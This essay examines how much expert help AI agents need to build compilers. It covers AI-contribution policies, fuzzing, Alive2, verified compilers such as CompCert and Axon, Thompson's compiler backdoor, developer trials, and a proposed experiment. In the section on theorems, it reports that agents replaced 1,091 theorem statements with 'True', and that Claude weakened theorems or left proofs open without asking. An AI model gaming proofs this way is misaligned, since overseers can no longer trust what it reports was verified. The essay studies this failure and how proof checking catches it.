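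Reymont gives his side in the forum thread *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*. He isn't a compiler developer by trade and describes himself as a user, perhaps a power user, who couldn't debug OCaml programs on his Mac. He used to "sulk" when a tool lacked something he needed, but with an AI he could try to build it. That is a strong argument for letting people contribute this way, because few users could have written a feature like this by hand.

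But someone replying in the same thread pointed out that the need had been known for years. The difficult part was finding a design that the maintainers agreed would not be too much work to maintain, because anyone who later changed a stage of the compiler would also have to keep the debugging information correct. Claude could write the code quickly, but Reymont couldn't settle the design by sending the maintainers 13,000 lines of finished code.

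Copyright was also a reasonable worry, because OxCaml, a version of OCaml from the trading firm Jane Street, already had native debugging on the Mac, and a model might have reproduced parts of it. Reymont had an AI compare the submission with OxCaml's code, and it reported substantial differences. This offered little reassurance, because the maintainers would have had to check the comparison too. Under LLVM's policy, contributors are responsible for copyright compliance, and regenerating protected code with an AI does not remove the copyright.

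Sumner merged a million lines into Bun without reading all of them, and his own team repaired the regressions that followed. For OCaml, 13,000 lines were too many because its maintainers would have had to fix faults in code they had neither written nor asked for, without knowing whether Reymont would still be there to help.

The refusal did not ban AI-generated code from OCaml. A reply in JF's thread *Rejecting AI-generated code* describes the project's practice as lenient and "merit-based", and mentions a core maintainer who occasionally uses language models for less central parts, such as tests.

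### Why Zig bans AI-written code

In *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*, Cro (2026) draws on experience at the Zig Software Foundation to explain the Zig project's AI ban. Maintainers often spend more time helping a newcomer get a change right than they would making it themselves. They help anyway, because some newcomers stay and become trusted experts. Cro compares this to poker, where "you play the person, not the cards".

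Maintainers learn little about a contributor from code that a language model wrote. If the contributor also passes the reviewer's questions to the model and copies out its answers, nobody learns anything from the time spent on explanations. Cro says this has happened repeatedly. Zig has also received AI-written changes that didn't compile, and first contributions of 10,000 lines. Meanwhile, good changes from other people have waited a long time for review.

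Cro accepts that someone who uses AI could still be a good contributor, but thinks it makes no sense to bet on such people while there are plenty of others. This is a good argument for a rule about newcomers, but it is less convincing for contributors who have already earned the team's trust, since they know the code and would notice many of a model's mistakes. LLVM's rules let those contributors use AI, but reviewers then have to work out who has really read their own patch. A ban is simpler to explain, even if nobody can reliably detect every violation.

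Willison (2026) reported in April that Bun's developers had made compilation four times faster in their own copy of the Zig compiler, but didn't plan to offer the improvement to Zig because of its ban. A core Zig contributor said the project would have refused the patch anyway. The patch made the compiler analyze several parts of a program at once, which Zig's developers had long planned to do themselves. That change also has consequences for the language itself. Although the speedup was real, judging whether it was worth those consequences took someone who knew the plans for the language.

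## Which parts of expert review can automatic checks replace?

A large part of reviewing a compiler change is working out whether it could turn a correct program into a wrong one. Automatic checks can now do much of that work. They range from testing the compiler on many random programs to proving a whole compiler correct, and each leaves something for a person to decide.

### Random programs

Csmith, one of the fuzzers that exposed CCC's miscompilations, generates random C programs that each end by printing a checksum of their global variables. A tester builds each program with several compilers and compares the checksums, a method called differential testing.

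To avoid undefined behavior, Csmith puts risky operations inside functions that check them first. In simplified form, its addition looks like this:

```c
int safe_add(int a, int b) {
    if ((b > 0 && a > INT_MAX - b) ||
        (b < 0 && a < INT_MIN - b))
        return a;
    return a + b;
}
```

If the sum would overflow, the function returns `a` and the program continues. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr, 2011) reported that Csmith had found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM.

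Csmith now struggles to find new bugs in the latest GCC and Clang, according to *FunFuzz* (2026). One weakness is that its checks hide simple patterns that optimizers look for, such as a plain addition. YARPGen needs far fewer checks because it calculates the variables' values while it writes the program and changes any operation that would overflow. *Bug Histories as Sources of Compiler Fuzzing Mutators* (2025) reports that YARPGen found bugs after Csmith had stopped finding new ones. Language models can also write test programs with unusual combinations of features. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, describes fuzzers that found new bugs in GCC and LLVM by starting from such programs.

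A run of random tests with no failures limits how high a compiler's error rate on such programs is likely to be. If the compiler gets each program wrong with probability p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent programs is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. After Regehr's repairs, CCC handled about 200,000 new YARPGen programs correctly, so its error rate on such programs is very probably below one in 67,000.

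That figure applies only to the kinds of programs the fuzzer generates. The original Csmith generated programs without strings, fractions or recursion, and neither fuzzer tests whether a compiler rejects invalid code. People also have to deal with false alarms, such as the one that led a model to try to fix a bug CCC didn't have.

### Checking a rewrite for every input

Alive2 compares the code before and after an optimization and tries to prove, without running test programs, that the new code refines the old. If P(x) is the set of results the old code can produce on input x, and T(x) is the set the new code can produce, refinement means that T(x) ⊆ P(x) for every x, which is the condition for a correct compilation. If the old code gives poison, the new code may give any result, but it may not replace an ordinary value with poison.

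Alive2 turns both pieces of code into logical formulas in which the input bits are unknown. It then runs a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying such formulas, to look for an x for which T(x) contains a result that P(x) doesn't. If the solver finds such a counterexample, the rewrite is wrong. If it proves that none exists, the rewrite is right for every input.

Take a rule that replaces `x + 1 > x` with `true`, where x is a signed 8-bit number between −128 and 127:

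| x | Old code, if overflow wraps around | Old code, if the addition is marked `nsw` | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | true | true | true |
| 127 | false, because 127 + 1 gives −128 | poison | true |

Without the mark, the solver answers x = 127 and the rule is wrong. With the mark, the rule is valid.

A mark can also make a rewrite invalid. Suppose a rule turns (a + b) + c into a + (b + c) and marks all the additions `nsw`. For a = −100, b = 100 and c = 100, the old code calculates 0 and then 100. The new code starts with 100 + 100, which doesn't fit in a signed 8-bit integer, so it returns poison. The rule becomes valid if it leaves the marks off the new additions. A tester could try every combination of three 8-bit numbers, but three 64-bit numbers have 2^192 combinations, so a solver is the only practical way to cover them.

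*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee et al., 2021) reports that the tool found 47 new bugs in LLVM. The work also led to eight corrections to the manual that defines LLVM's IR. For those corrections, developers first had to decide what the code was supposed to mean.

Alive2 checks loops for only a limited number of iterations, and it can time out or encounter unsupported features. Xu and colleagues had to leave such cases out of their results. Alive2 also checks only the rewrites it is given, so it can't detect when a rule is too narrow, which was the agents' most common fault on InstCombine.

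### What CompCert's theorem says

CompCert is an optimizing C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved correct with Rocq, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The first version took about three person-years of work over five years, according to Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*. Its theorem covers all the C programs it accepts, so no tester has to pick examples. In simplified form:

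compile(p) = OK(a) ⟹ every observable behavior of a is a possible behavior of p

Here p is the typed syntax tree of a C program without undefined behavior, and a is the resulting assembly program. Observable behavior includes what the program reads and writes, and whether and how it ends.

For each compiler pass, the proof defines when a point in the old program's run matches a point in the new one's, for instance when a certain register holds the value of a certain variable. It then shows that if the two runs match at one point, they will still match later. Since no pass adds new behaviors, the whole chain adds none either. For register allocation, an unproved algorithm instead proposes which registers hold which values, and a proved checker accepts or rejects each proposal.

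The theorem leaves out the steps before the syntax tree and after the assembly program:

- the preprocessor, the parser and the type checker
- the code that prints the assembly program as text
- the assembler and the linker.

CompCert's correctness proof relies on human-written formal descriptions of C and the processor, on the Rocq proof assistant, and on the tools that turn CompCert's source code into a program. It does not cover programs that CompCert rejects.

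The bugs that Csmith exposed in CompCert match these boundaries closely. Yang and colleagues found six miscompilations in the unproved part of CompCert's front end. One made `-1 <= (1 && x)`, which is always true, evaluate to false. In a separate bug, CompCert put −44,432 into a PowerPC instruction field that holds only 16 bits. The proof allowed this because the formal description of the processor omitted the limit, but the assembler caught the error. Leroy then extended the proof to more of the front end, and about six years of processor time spent testing the new version revealed no miscompilations.

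The tradeoff is that CompCert's code runs more slowly. Wang and colleagues tested 29 small programs and found that they took about 20% less time to run when compiled with GCC's `-O2` setting than with CompCert.

### Compilers that agents wrote and proved

Agents have greatly reduced the work of writing such proofs. Claude Code wrote Rinard's compiler Axon, which translates a small Fortran-like language into ARM assembly, and its proofs in 34 days. It used Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language. Theorems and their proofs make up 30,997 of the 38,188 lines. Rinard (2026) explains in *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* that he never read the proved code.

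Axon's optimizations are not themselves proved correct. Each one must produce a certificate with its result, a list of facts such as "this variable is 3 at this point". A checker that has been proved correct uses these facts to compare the program before and after the optimization. If the certificate fails the check, Axon discards the optimized code and keeps the slower version.

In one case, an optimization assumed that a variable set to a constant in a loop keeps that value throughout the loop. This is false if the loop sets the variable twice. The checker rejected the optimization for such loops and accepted it for the rest, so the bug reduced speed somewhat but never produced a wrong result. Later, the agent suggested a new way to allocate registers that made programs up to 1.85 times faster. Rinard could use it immediately without reading it, whereas an LLVM reviewer would have had to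 look for miscompilations.

One expert and many agents produced a Lean version of CompCert in about six weeks. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6 Astra and used at least 83.5 billion tokens. Wang and colleagues classified the expert's 1,071 messages. Of these, 951 organized the work, 117 reviewed or discussed technical points, and only three proposed a technical solution, one of which an agent had to correct. A question such as "why does this proof fail?" counts as discussion but can still steer an agent, so three is a low estimate of the expert's technical influence. The agents also had CompCert's original proofs to follow.

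In 24 hours without human input, GPT-6 Astra added three optimization passes, with proofs, to the verified port of CompCert and changed some existing rules. The 29 small programs then ran in 11.7% less time than when compiled with the original CompCert. The agent had tuned its changes on these programs, so other programs may speed up less. Agents that extended LLVM had caused miscompilations on several tasks, but here the theorem ruled out miscompilations in the proved part of the compiler.

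Smaller projects support the same conclusion. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) reports using Claude Code to produce a 7,800-line proof for one pass of CertiCoq, a verified compiler, in about 96 hours. Human experts had needed several months to write the proof for a closely related pass, but Claude could use it as a template. According to *log who watches the watchers*, ten agents built and verified a version of the compression library zlib in Lean.

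### Proving the finished program

One can prove properties of the machine code a compiler produces instead of proving the compiler correct. The proof then holds regardless of whether the compiler has bugs or who wrote it.

Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to turn existing fuzz tests for 123 open-source libraries into theorems (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Fuzz tests are small programs that feed arbitrary data to a library and check for crashes. A fuzzer can try millions of inputs, but the proofs cover every input below 64 megabytes. The proofs contain about 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

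EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 fuzz tests exit normally, without crashes, memory errors or failed assertions. The proofs don't cover library code that those tests can't reach, and they assume that formal models of a RISC-V processor and of Linux are accurate.

The work also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) on the Russian news site OpenNET. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

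Code can run without crashing and still produce wrong output. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input, for example, would never crash. For zlib in the Linux kernel, Claude therefore also proved that the code follows the published standard for the compression format.

Ordinary PCs use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. The security firm Zellic has published a proof that covers a complete x86 Linux program, including its C library. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, mentions that one advantage of verifying the compiled program is not having to trust a compiler. But such a proof has to be redone for each program, unlike a proof about a compiler, which covers everything it compiles. A user of an AI-written compiler could reasonably use proofs of individual programs for a few critical ones.

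### Is it the right theorem?

It doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because the proof checker will reject it, as Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025). But the checker won't necessarily reject a nonsensical theorem, as the port of CompCert showed.

Wang and colleagues had agents translate the definitions and theorem statements first and most of the proofs later, so that many agents could work at once. The translation compiled without errors, but other agents compared it with the original and found that it had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with `True`. Lean would have accepted a one-word proof of each, and the port would have looked finished while proving much less than CompCert does.

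Another theorem, about fractional numbers, was missing two of its assumptions. The agents couldn't prove it and eventually found a counterexample. Proof attempts tend to expose a theorem that is too strong to be true, but one that is too weak is easier to prove, so somebody has to notice the weakness.

Agents have a reason to weaken theorems when they get stuck. During the work on Axon, Claude sometimes weakened theorems without asking, added assumptions, or left part of a proof open and argued that this was acceptable. Rinard also had Claude prove that Axon compiles every well-formed program. Without that theorem, a compiler that rejected every program would have met the other correctness requirements.

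A theorem can also be strong and still describe the wrong machine. Axon combines a multiplication and an addition into a single ARM instruction. Its model of the processor rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition, but a real ARM chip rounds only once. With two-digit decimals, 1.1 × 1.1 − 1.2 shows the difference:

- Rounding twice: 1.21 becomes 1.2, and 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.
- Rounding once: 1.21 − 1.2 = 0.01.

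An optimized program can therefore give a result that the theorem rules out, as Rinard acknowledges. Separately, a test showed that Axon had stored values in a register that Apple reserves on its computers. The processor model did not include Apple's rule because it describes only the hardware.

A person would have to read only Axon's definition of the language, its model of the processor, its parser and the code that prints the assembly text. Together these parts have about 1,900 lines, or 5% of the total, but Rinard only skimmed them and found them plausible.

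Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models. They work for a verification company that sells help with this, but the two compilers are evidence for their claim. Agents can do much of the checking when a trusted original exists, as they did for CompCert. A new language has no original, so although an agent can point out contradictions and surprising consequences in the definition, somebody still has to say which behavior they wanted. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that people mean very different things by "formally verified", so the first thing to ask about a verified compiler is what was proved.

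### A backdoor that isn't in the source code

All of this assumes that the compiler a user runs really comes from the source code that somebody checked. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture from 1984, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed how an attacker could break that connection:

1. The attacker changes a compiler's source code so that it recognizes the login program and adds a secret password when compiling it.
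2. The attacker adds a second change, which recognizes the compiler's own source code and inserts both changes into it.
3. The attacker compiles this version, installs it and restores the original source code.

From then on, the installed compiler inserts both changes into every compiler it builds from the clean source code, so reading that code doesn't reveal them.

A byte-identical bootstrap doesn't reveal a compiler backdoor either. If stage 1 contains the backdoor, it puts it into stage 2, which puts it into stage 3, and stages 2 and 3 match exactly. *TinyMonOS* therefore goes too far in claiming that the match between its stages shows the toolchain no longer depends on the human-written compiler that built stage 1.

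There is also an innocent version of the problem. TinyMonOS's compiler once read `\b`, which stands for the backspace character, as the letter b. Suppose the agent had repaired it with this line:

```c
case 'b': return '\b';
```

Backspace is character number 8, but the line doesn't contain that number. GCC would supply the 8 when building stage 1, which would pass it on to stage 2 and stage 3. If the faulty compiler had built the repaired one instead, it would have inserted the letter b, and every later generation would have repeated the mistake.

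David A. Wheeler developed a test for this, diverse double-compiling, which needs a second compiler that is unlikely to contain the same backdoor. To check a compiler that was built by compiling its own source code:

1. Compile the source code with the second compiler.
2. Use the result to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare this second result with the compiler under suspicion, byte for byte.

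The program produced in the first step contains different instructions from the suspect compiler because another compiler generated them, but it should behave as the source code says. In the second step, it should therefore produce exactly the same output as the suspect would if the suspect matched its source code. Wheeler applied the test to GCC in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, using Intel's compiler as the second compiler.

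A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source code, unless the second compiler has the same backdoor. A mismatch can have a harmless cause, such as a compiler writing the date into its output. To run the test on TinyMonOS, somebody would only have to start the bootstrap from Clang instead of GCC and check that the second stage comes out the same.

The test can't find a backdoor or bug in the source code itself, which is the more likely place for one when an agent wrote the compiler. Somebody still has to read the code or prove it correct.

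### Design, error messages and usefulness

The first working version of the Lean port satisfied its correctness theorem but was too slow to finish some of the planned tests. Benchmarks can catch such problems automatically. Even after the agents sped up the port, it took about twice as long as CompCert to compile the small programs, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable.

Maintenance is harder to measure. The core of the port has 391,963 lines, compared with 149,038 in the original. When somebody changes it, Lean will report every proof that no longer works. But it won't show whether the compiler is divided into sensible parts, or how many proofs a new feature will require rewriting. Rinard noticed that Claude tended to keep Axon's existing structure and avoid changes that affected many parts at once, though it handled them well when pushed to make them.

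CompCert's theorem applies only when compilation succeeds, so it doesn't cover error messages. A compiler that reported every typing mistake with only the word "error" could satisfy it. A test can check that a message mentions the right line, but a programmer has to judge whether the message helped.

Axon's language also has no procedures, so programmers can't define their own functions, and its arrays have only one dimension. Leaving out procedures and multidimensional arrays made the proofs much easier. Rinard suggests that these limits may not matter once agents write most code, since agents can translate richer programs into the simple language. That may be true, but a proof can't show whether anyone would want to use the language.

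## What tests would show how much expert help is needed?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which the same model builds the same compiler several times, with an expert's help in some runs and without it in others. Comparing existing projects is a poor substitute because they differ in so many ways. Sumner had a newer model than Carlini, about eight times the budget, a finished program to translate and years of experience with that program. Any of these could explain why the new Bun soon ran on millions of machines, while CCC's README advises against using CCC.

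The published projects are also a biased sample. Suppose 100 people ask an agent for a compiler, give it no help, and ten of them get one. If all ten write about it but only three of the other 90 do, the success rate among published projects will be 77% (10 of 13), when the true rate is 10%.

A complete record of a project shows what help the agent received, but not whether the agent needed it. Many of Monperrus's prompts for TinyMonOS, for example, just told the agent to go ahead, and it may not have needed all of them. An agent may also have needed help that doesn't appear in any log, such as the decades of work on GCC that Carlini's agents relied on. To find out whether an agent needed a particular kind of help, researchers have to remove it and see whether the agent still succeeds.

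### Taking away the AI

METR has run a similar experiment, but it varied access to AI rather than expert help. In the first half of 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI tools for each task. They took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR (2026).

The AI tools of early 2025 are long out of date, but the developers' misjudgment is still relevant. They predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and after finishing they still believed it had made them faster. Sumner's and Toub's estimates of how long their ports would have taken without agents are also impressions, but the savings they claim are so large that an error of this size wouldn't turn them into losses.

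METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first one, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers even these figures unreliable, because the half of the experiment without AI had started to break down:

- Some developers refused to take part, since they would have had to do half their work without AI.
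- Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand.
- One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was off limits.
- Some worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

METR therefore thinks the true savings were probably larger. One remedy it suggests is to give every developer a fixed task instead of letting them choose their own.

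An experiment that takes away the expert would avoid some of these problems, since an agent won't drop out because it has to work alone. But an engineer who sees a run going wrong will be tempted to step in, which could spoil the experiment, so nobody should watch the unassisted runs.

Another METR study, from August 2025, did have agents work alone on real tasks from open-source projects. According to METR's *Research Update* (2025), staff first built and tested a development environment for each task, so the agents didn't have to install anything. This was fair, because the projects' human maintainers already have such an environment, but it was still help that a success rate for agents working "alone" doesn't account for.

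### What the AI companies count

AI companies can observe far more work than a trial can, because their staff use agents all day. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October its agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents.

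The success rate can rise because researchers get better at choosing which tasks to delegate, even if the agents don't improve. Suppose researchers hand over 100 tasks and the agents complete 23. If the researchers learn to recognize 50 of the 77 tasks the agents would fail and do those themselves, the same agents will complete 23 of the remaining 50, or 46%. Better models surely explain much of the actual increase, but we can't tell how much from the figures.

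The success rate also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Compiler work is probably more like the second kind.

OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), counted the help as well. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, agents succeeded at more than 70% of these tasks overall but at only about 35% without any intervention. This is a rough calculation because the two reports used different methods. Some of the tasks that involved help might also have succeeded without it. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome.

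Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that about 88% of the code changes Google DeepMind counted still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise finds that agents have automated some parts of AI research and development but "humans remain involved".

Another measure, used by Anthropic, is the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Some of the ratings behind the 26% figure came from Claude.

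| Company | Share of work credited to AI | What it is a share of | When the work counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October | 46% | Two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers delegated | The agent succeeds and no human intervenes |
| Anthropic, August | 26% | AI research and development, weighted by human working time | Claude does most of the task from a broad prompt, under supervision |
| Google DeepMind, October | About 12% | Code changes | No human steers or contributes |

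This table does not show that OpenAI's agents need the least help. Under Google's definition, a single sentence of advice apparently counts as much as writing half the change by hand. Under Anthropic's, a task can count as Claude's work even if somebody supervised it throughout. All three figures describe how people and agents divided the work, which depends on habit, company rules and trust as well as on what the agents could have done alone.

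These records also differ greatly from benchmark results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of the longest tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time. The estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times longer than those based on OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than those based on Google's. Part of the gap may come from Naam's method, which converts scores on other benchmarks into task lengths. But benchmarks also specify exactly what counts as success, which colleagues often don't do when they request work. A compiler's users will keep making such loosely specified requests for years, so a test of how much expert help is needed should continue after the compiler first works.

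### Experts interrupt more

Counting how often people step in is simple, but it is not a reliable measure of how much help an AI system needs. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of Claude Code in which new users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, according to Anthropic's text as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The higher rate among experienced users doesn't show that Claude needs more help when they use it.

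Experienced users probably interrupt Claude more often because they supervise it differently. New users more often approve each action before Claude takes it, so they seldom have to stop it halfway. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users instead step in when something goes wrong. They may also attempt harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions.

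Counting approvals would be even less useful. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* suggests that many of them click without reading. Someone who approves 200 requests in a day may have contributed nothing, even though the count would suggest close supervision.

### A proposed experiment

The design that follows is a proposal. Researchers would fix the task, the model, the harness and the budget, and change only the help. A computer would assign each run at random to one of five levels before it starts:

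| Level of help | What the agents get | What a person does during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The C standard, the processor's manual and a simulator of the processor | Nothing |
| Tests | The same, plus GCC for comparison and a test suite written by experts | Nothing |
| Novice direction | The same as for Tests | A programmer who has never worked on a compiler gives instructions and answers questions, for up to 20 hours |
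| Expert direction | The same as for Tests | A compiler engineer does this instead, also for up to 20 hours |
| Expert review | The same as for Tests | A compiler engineer directs the agents and also reads every change before it goes in |

Including novices separates the effect of expertise from the effect of attention. A person can help just by noticing that the score has been stuck for a week, as Phargo's author did without knowing Rust. If novices and experts produce equally good compilers with the same model, the agents needed supervision but not compiler expertise.

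Every run would end when the agents submit their work or the money runs out. Carlini's experiment had no such rule. Tom Adamczewski, who develops MirrorCode, said on an Epoch AI podcast that he had the impression Carlini stopped mostly on gut feeling, or perhaps had just wanted to spend $20,000. Stopping that way is fine for a demonstration, but researchers who can extend the runs they like will favor some levels over others without meaning to.

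The researchers would count every run, including those that crash in the first hour. This matters most for runs that a supervisor abandons after losing interest, because dropping them would make the levels with human direction look better than they are. METR's second trial had a similar problem, since it was missing the tasks that developers least wanted to do by hand.

Each level with human direction would also need several supervisors. If one engineer directed all ten runs at a level, the results would mostly reflect that engineer's skill, which would improve from run to run.

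### Logging the help

The researchers would record how many minutes each intervention took and what it contained. The minutes have to include reading and thinking, because an expert may study the agents' output for three hours and then type one sentence, or nothing if everything is fine. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners in which much of the human work shifted from writing code to verifying results. A log of prompts alone would miss most of that verification.

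Someone who doesn't know how the run ended would then sort the interventions by content, for example into go-aheads, reports of a fault, explanations of a fault, design decisions and code. If runs with expert direction do better, the categories may suggest why but can't prove it. Supervisors give more advice when a run is in trouble, so advice may be correlated with failure even if it helps.

The results should report expert preparation time separately, both in total and per run. If experts spend 400 hours on a test suite and 40 runs use it, the average is ten hours per run, but anyone building just one compiler would need all 400.

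### What "help needed" would mean

Number the levels from 1 to 5, and let s_k be the probability that a run at level k produces an acceptable compiler. For a chosen threshold t, the help needed is the lowest level that reaches it:

help needed = min { k : s_k ≥ t }

Suppose the agents' true success rates are 10% with a specification, 40% with tests, 50% with a novice, 80% with an expert's direction and 90% with an expert's review. They then need an expert's direction to reach a threshold of 80%, but only tests to reach 40%. A report of how much help they need is therefore incomplete without the threshold.

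A low success threshold may be good enough for some purposes. At a success rate of 40%, three independent attempts have a 78% chance of producing at least one acceptable compiler (1 − 0.6³), but somebody has to identify it. If the tests can do that, the buyer can pay for several attempts and doesn't need an expert. The buyer still needs one if all three compilers pass the tests but two of them miscompile other programs.

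The definition also assumes that more help never hurts. This may be false, since an engineer can push agents towards a bad design. If the success rate falls from one level to the next, the researchers should report all five rates instead of a single level.

### A processor that no model has seen

The proposed experiment would use a processor with an unpublished manual to limit how much agents can rely on their memory of GCC and LLVM. The processor must also differ from existing ones in ways that affect the compiler's design. If it were just RISC-V with renamed instructions, a model could reproduce LLVM's RISC-V code from memory and change the names. A processor with very few registers, or with unusual rules about which instructions can read memory, would force the agents to make their own design decisions.

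Keeping C as the source language lets experimenters test the compiler with fuzzers and tens of thousands of existing programs. The drawback is that the agents' training will still have covered how to parse and optimize C. A companion experiment could instead use an unpublished language on an ordinary processor. It would need its own test programs, and someone would have to translate a few dozen of them into C and compile them with GCC or LLVM to get a baseline for speed. It would also test whether agents can work out what a new language means from its specification alone, which the main experiment can't do.

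The researchers would have to write their own LLVM backend for the new processor and keep it secret. They would use it to find out which programs can run on the processor and how fast. Writing it would probably take more work than any other part of the preparation, though agents could do some of it.

### Judging the compilers

Each compiler would go through the same measurements, and the researchers would publish the pass marks before the first run.

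Fuzzers would generate valid C programs for a fixed number of hours. The researchers would count distinct bugs rather than failing programs, since one bug, such as CCC's handling of `-8u`, can break thousands of programs. They would also add programs that a C compiler must reject, which CCC's tests lacked.

After the last run, the researchers would pick several hundred packages at random from a Linux distribution, build them with each compiler, and run the packages' own tests in the simulator. Picking them afterwards prevents agents and supervisors from preparing for particular packages. Some packages will fail with any compiler because they contain code for one specific processor, so the score should include only packages that the secret LLVM backend can handle.

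Speed tests should report both the average compared with LLVM and the worst case. Users will notice at once if programs run ten times slower on average. A program that works well for months and then takes hours over one task is harder to cope with. For example, SQLite compiled with CCC took two hours to run one database query.

A few weeks later, engineers who weren't involved in the runs would make the same change to every compiler, such as adding a new processor instruction or debugging information. They could use agents, as they would at work. The researchers would log the hours and count the faults each change introduced. This may be the most informative measurement, because it would show how much poor design hinders later work. Expert advice that didn't improve the test scores may still have saved the next team a month of work.

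Compiler engineers would also read the code and decide whether they would accept it as the basis for a real project, without knowing how much help the agents had. The organizers would have to remove the change history and any notes that mention a supervisor. Each compiler needs several readers, because maintainers in METR's grading study often rejected human patches that their projects had already merged. Including one compiler written by people would help. The readers should then guess the level of help for each compiler. If they guess much better than chance, their beliefs about the help may have influenced their verdicts, though they could also have guessed correctly because the well-supervised runs produced good code.

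### How many runs would it take?

Suppose ten runs with expert direction produce eight acceptable compilers, and ten with tests alone produce four. Chance alone could produce that gap. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, calculates how often it would produce one at least this large.

There are 12 successes among the 20 runs, and 125,970 ways to choose which 12 runs succeed. In 10,695 of them, the first group gets eight or more successes. In another 10,695, the second group does. If the help made no difference, all of these ways would be equally likely, so the chance of such a gap is

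(10,695 + 10,695) / 125,970 ≈ 0.17.

The two-sided p-value is about one in six, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear in about one of every six experiments even if expert help made no difference. Researchers usually want a p-value below one in 20. With eight successes in one group, the other could have no more than two to meet that threshold. At Carlini's price of $20,000 per run, the 20 runs would have cost $400,000 and left the question largely unanswered.

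Larger groups help quickly. With 16 successes in 20 runs against eight in 20, the proportions are the same but p falls to about 0.02. Researchers also have to plan for bad luck:

| Runs per level | Cost of two levels at $20,000 per run | Chance of p < 0.05 if the true rates are 80% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $400,000 | About 25% |
| 28 | $1.12 million | About 80% |

Determining how much help is needed is even harder, because researchers must judge whether the success rate reaches a threshold. Eight successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. To be 95% confident that the rate is at least 80%, researchers would need 14 successes in a row.

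The experts would cost less than the tokens. If each of 28 runs takes 20 hours of an engineer's time, the total is 560 hours, or $84,000 at the $150 an hour that METR paid in its first trial. Good compiler engineers may want more, and finding 28 of them, or even ten, could be harder than paying them.

The researchers can also learn more from each run by measuring how well the compiler works as well as whether it passes. A compiler that builds 94% of the packages and one that builds 3% both fail a 95% threshold. Comparing the average share of packages built, the number of faults or the hours of later work will often reveal a difference with far fewer runs. The researchers still need the threshold to say how much help is enough.

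### Cheaper versions

Using a cheap model would make the test less expensive. Huang and colleagues' agents wrote their C compiler for $44 in tokens, and 56 runs at that price would cost about $2,500. But the result would apply only to that model, since a weaker model may need help with things that a stronger one does by itself.

Researchers could also remove help from an existing project. TinyMonOS has a complete transcript, so they could restore the code as it was just before one of Monperrus's messages, leave that message out, and let the agent continue. The obvious message to test is his request for a toolchain that can compile itself. Ten continuations with the message and ten without it would show whether the agent would have set this goal itself. The same method could test help that came through the harness, for example by repeating Carlini's experiment without GCC as a reference for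 correct results.

Tests that remove expert help have limits. Later messages may make no sense once an earlier one is gone, so a script would have to replace them with neutral prompts to continue. Removing one piece of help at a time can also mislead. If a good test and an expert's hint would each have exposed the same fault, removing only one changes nothing, so both look unnecessary, even though removing both could make the project fail. The method also needs the original prompts and copies of the code saved at regular intervals. The prompts for CCC aren't public, and the Bun and Copilot ports depended on so much steering that we would learn little from leaving out one message.

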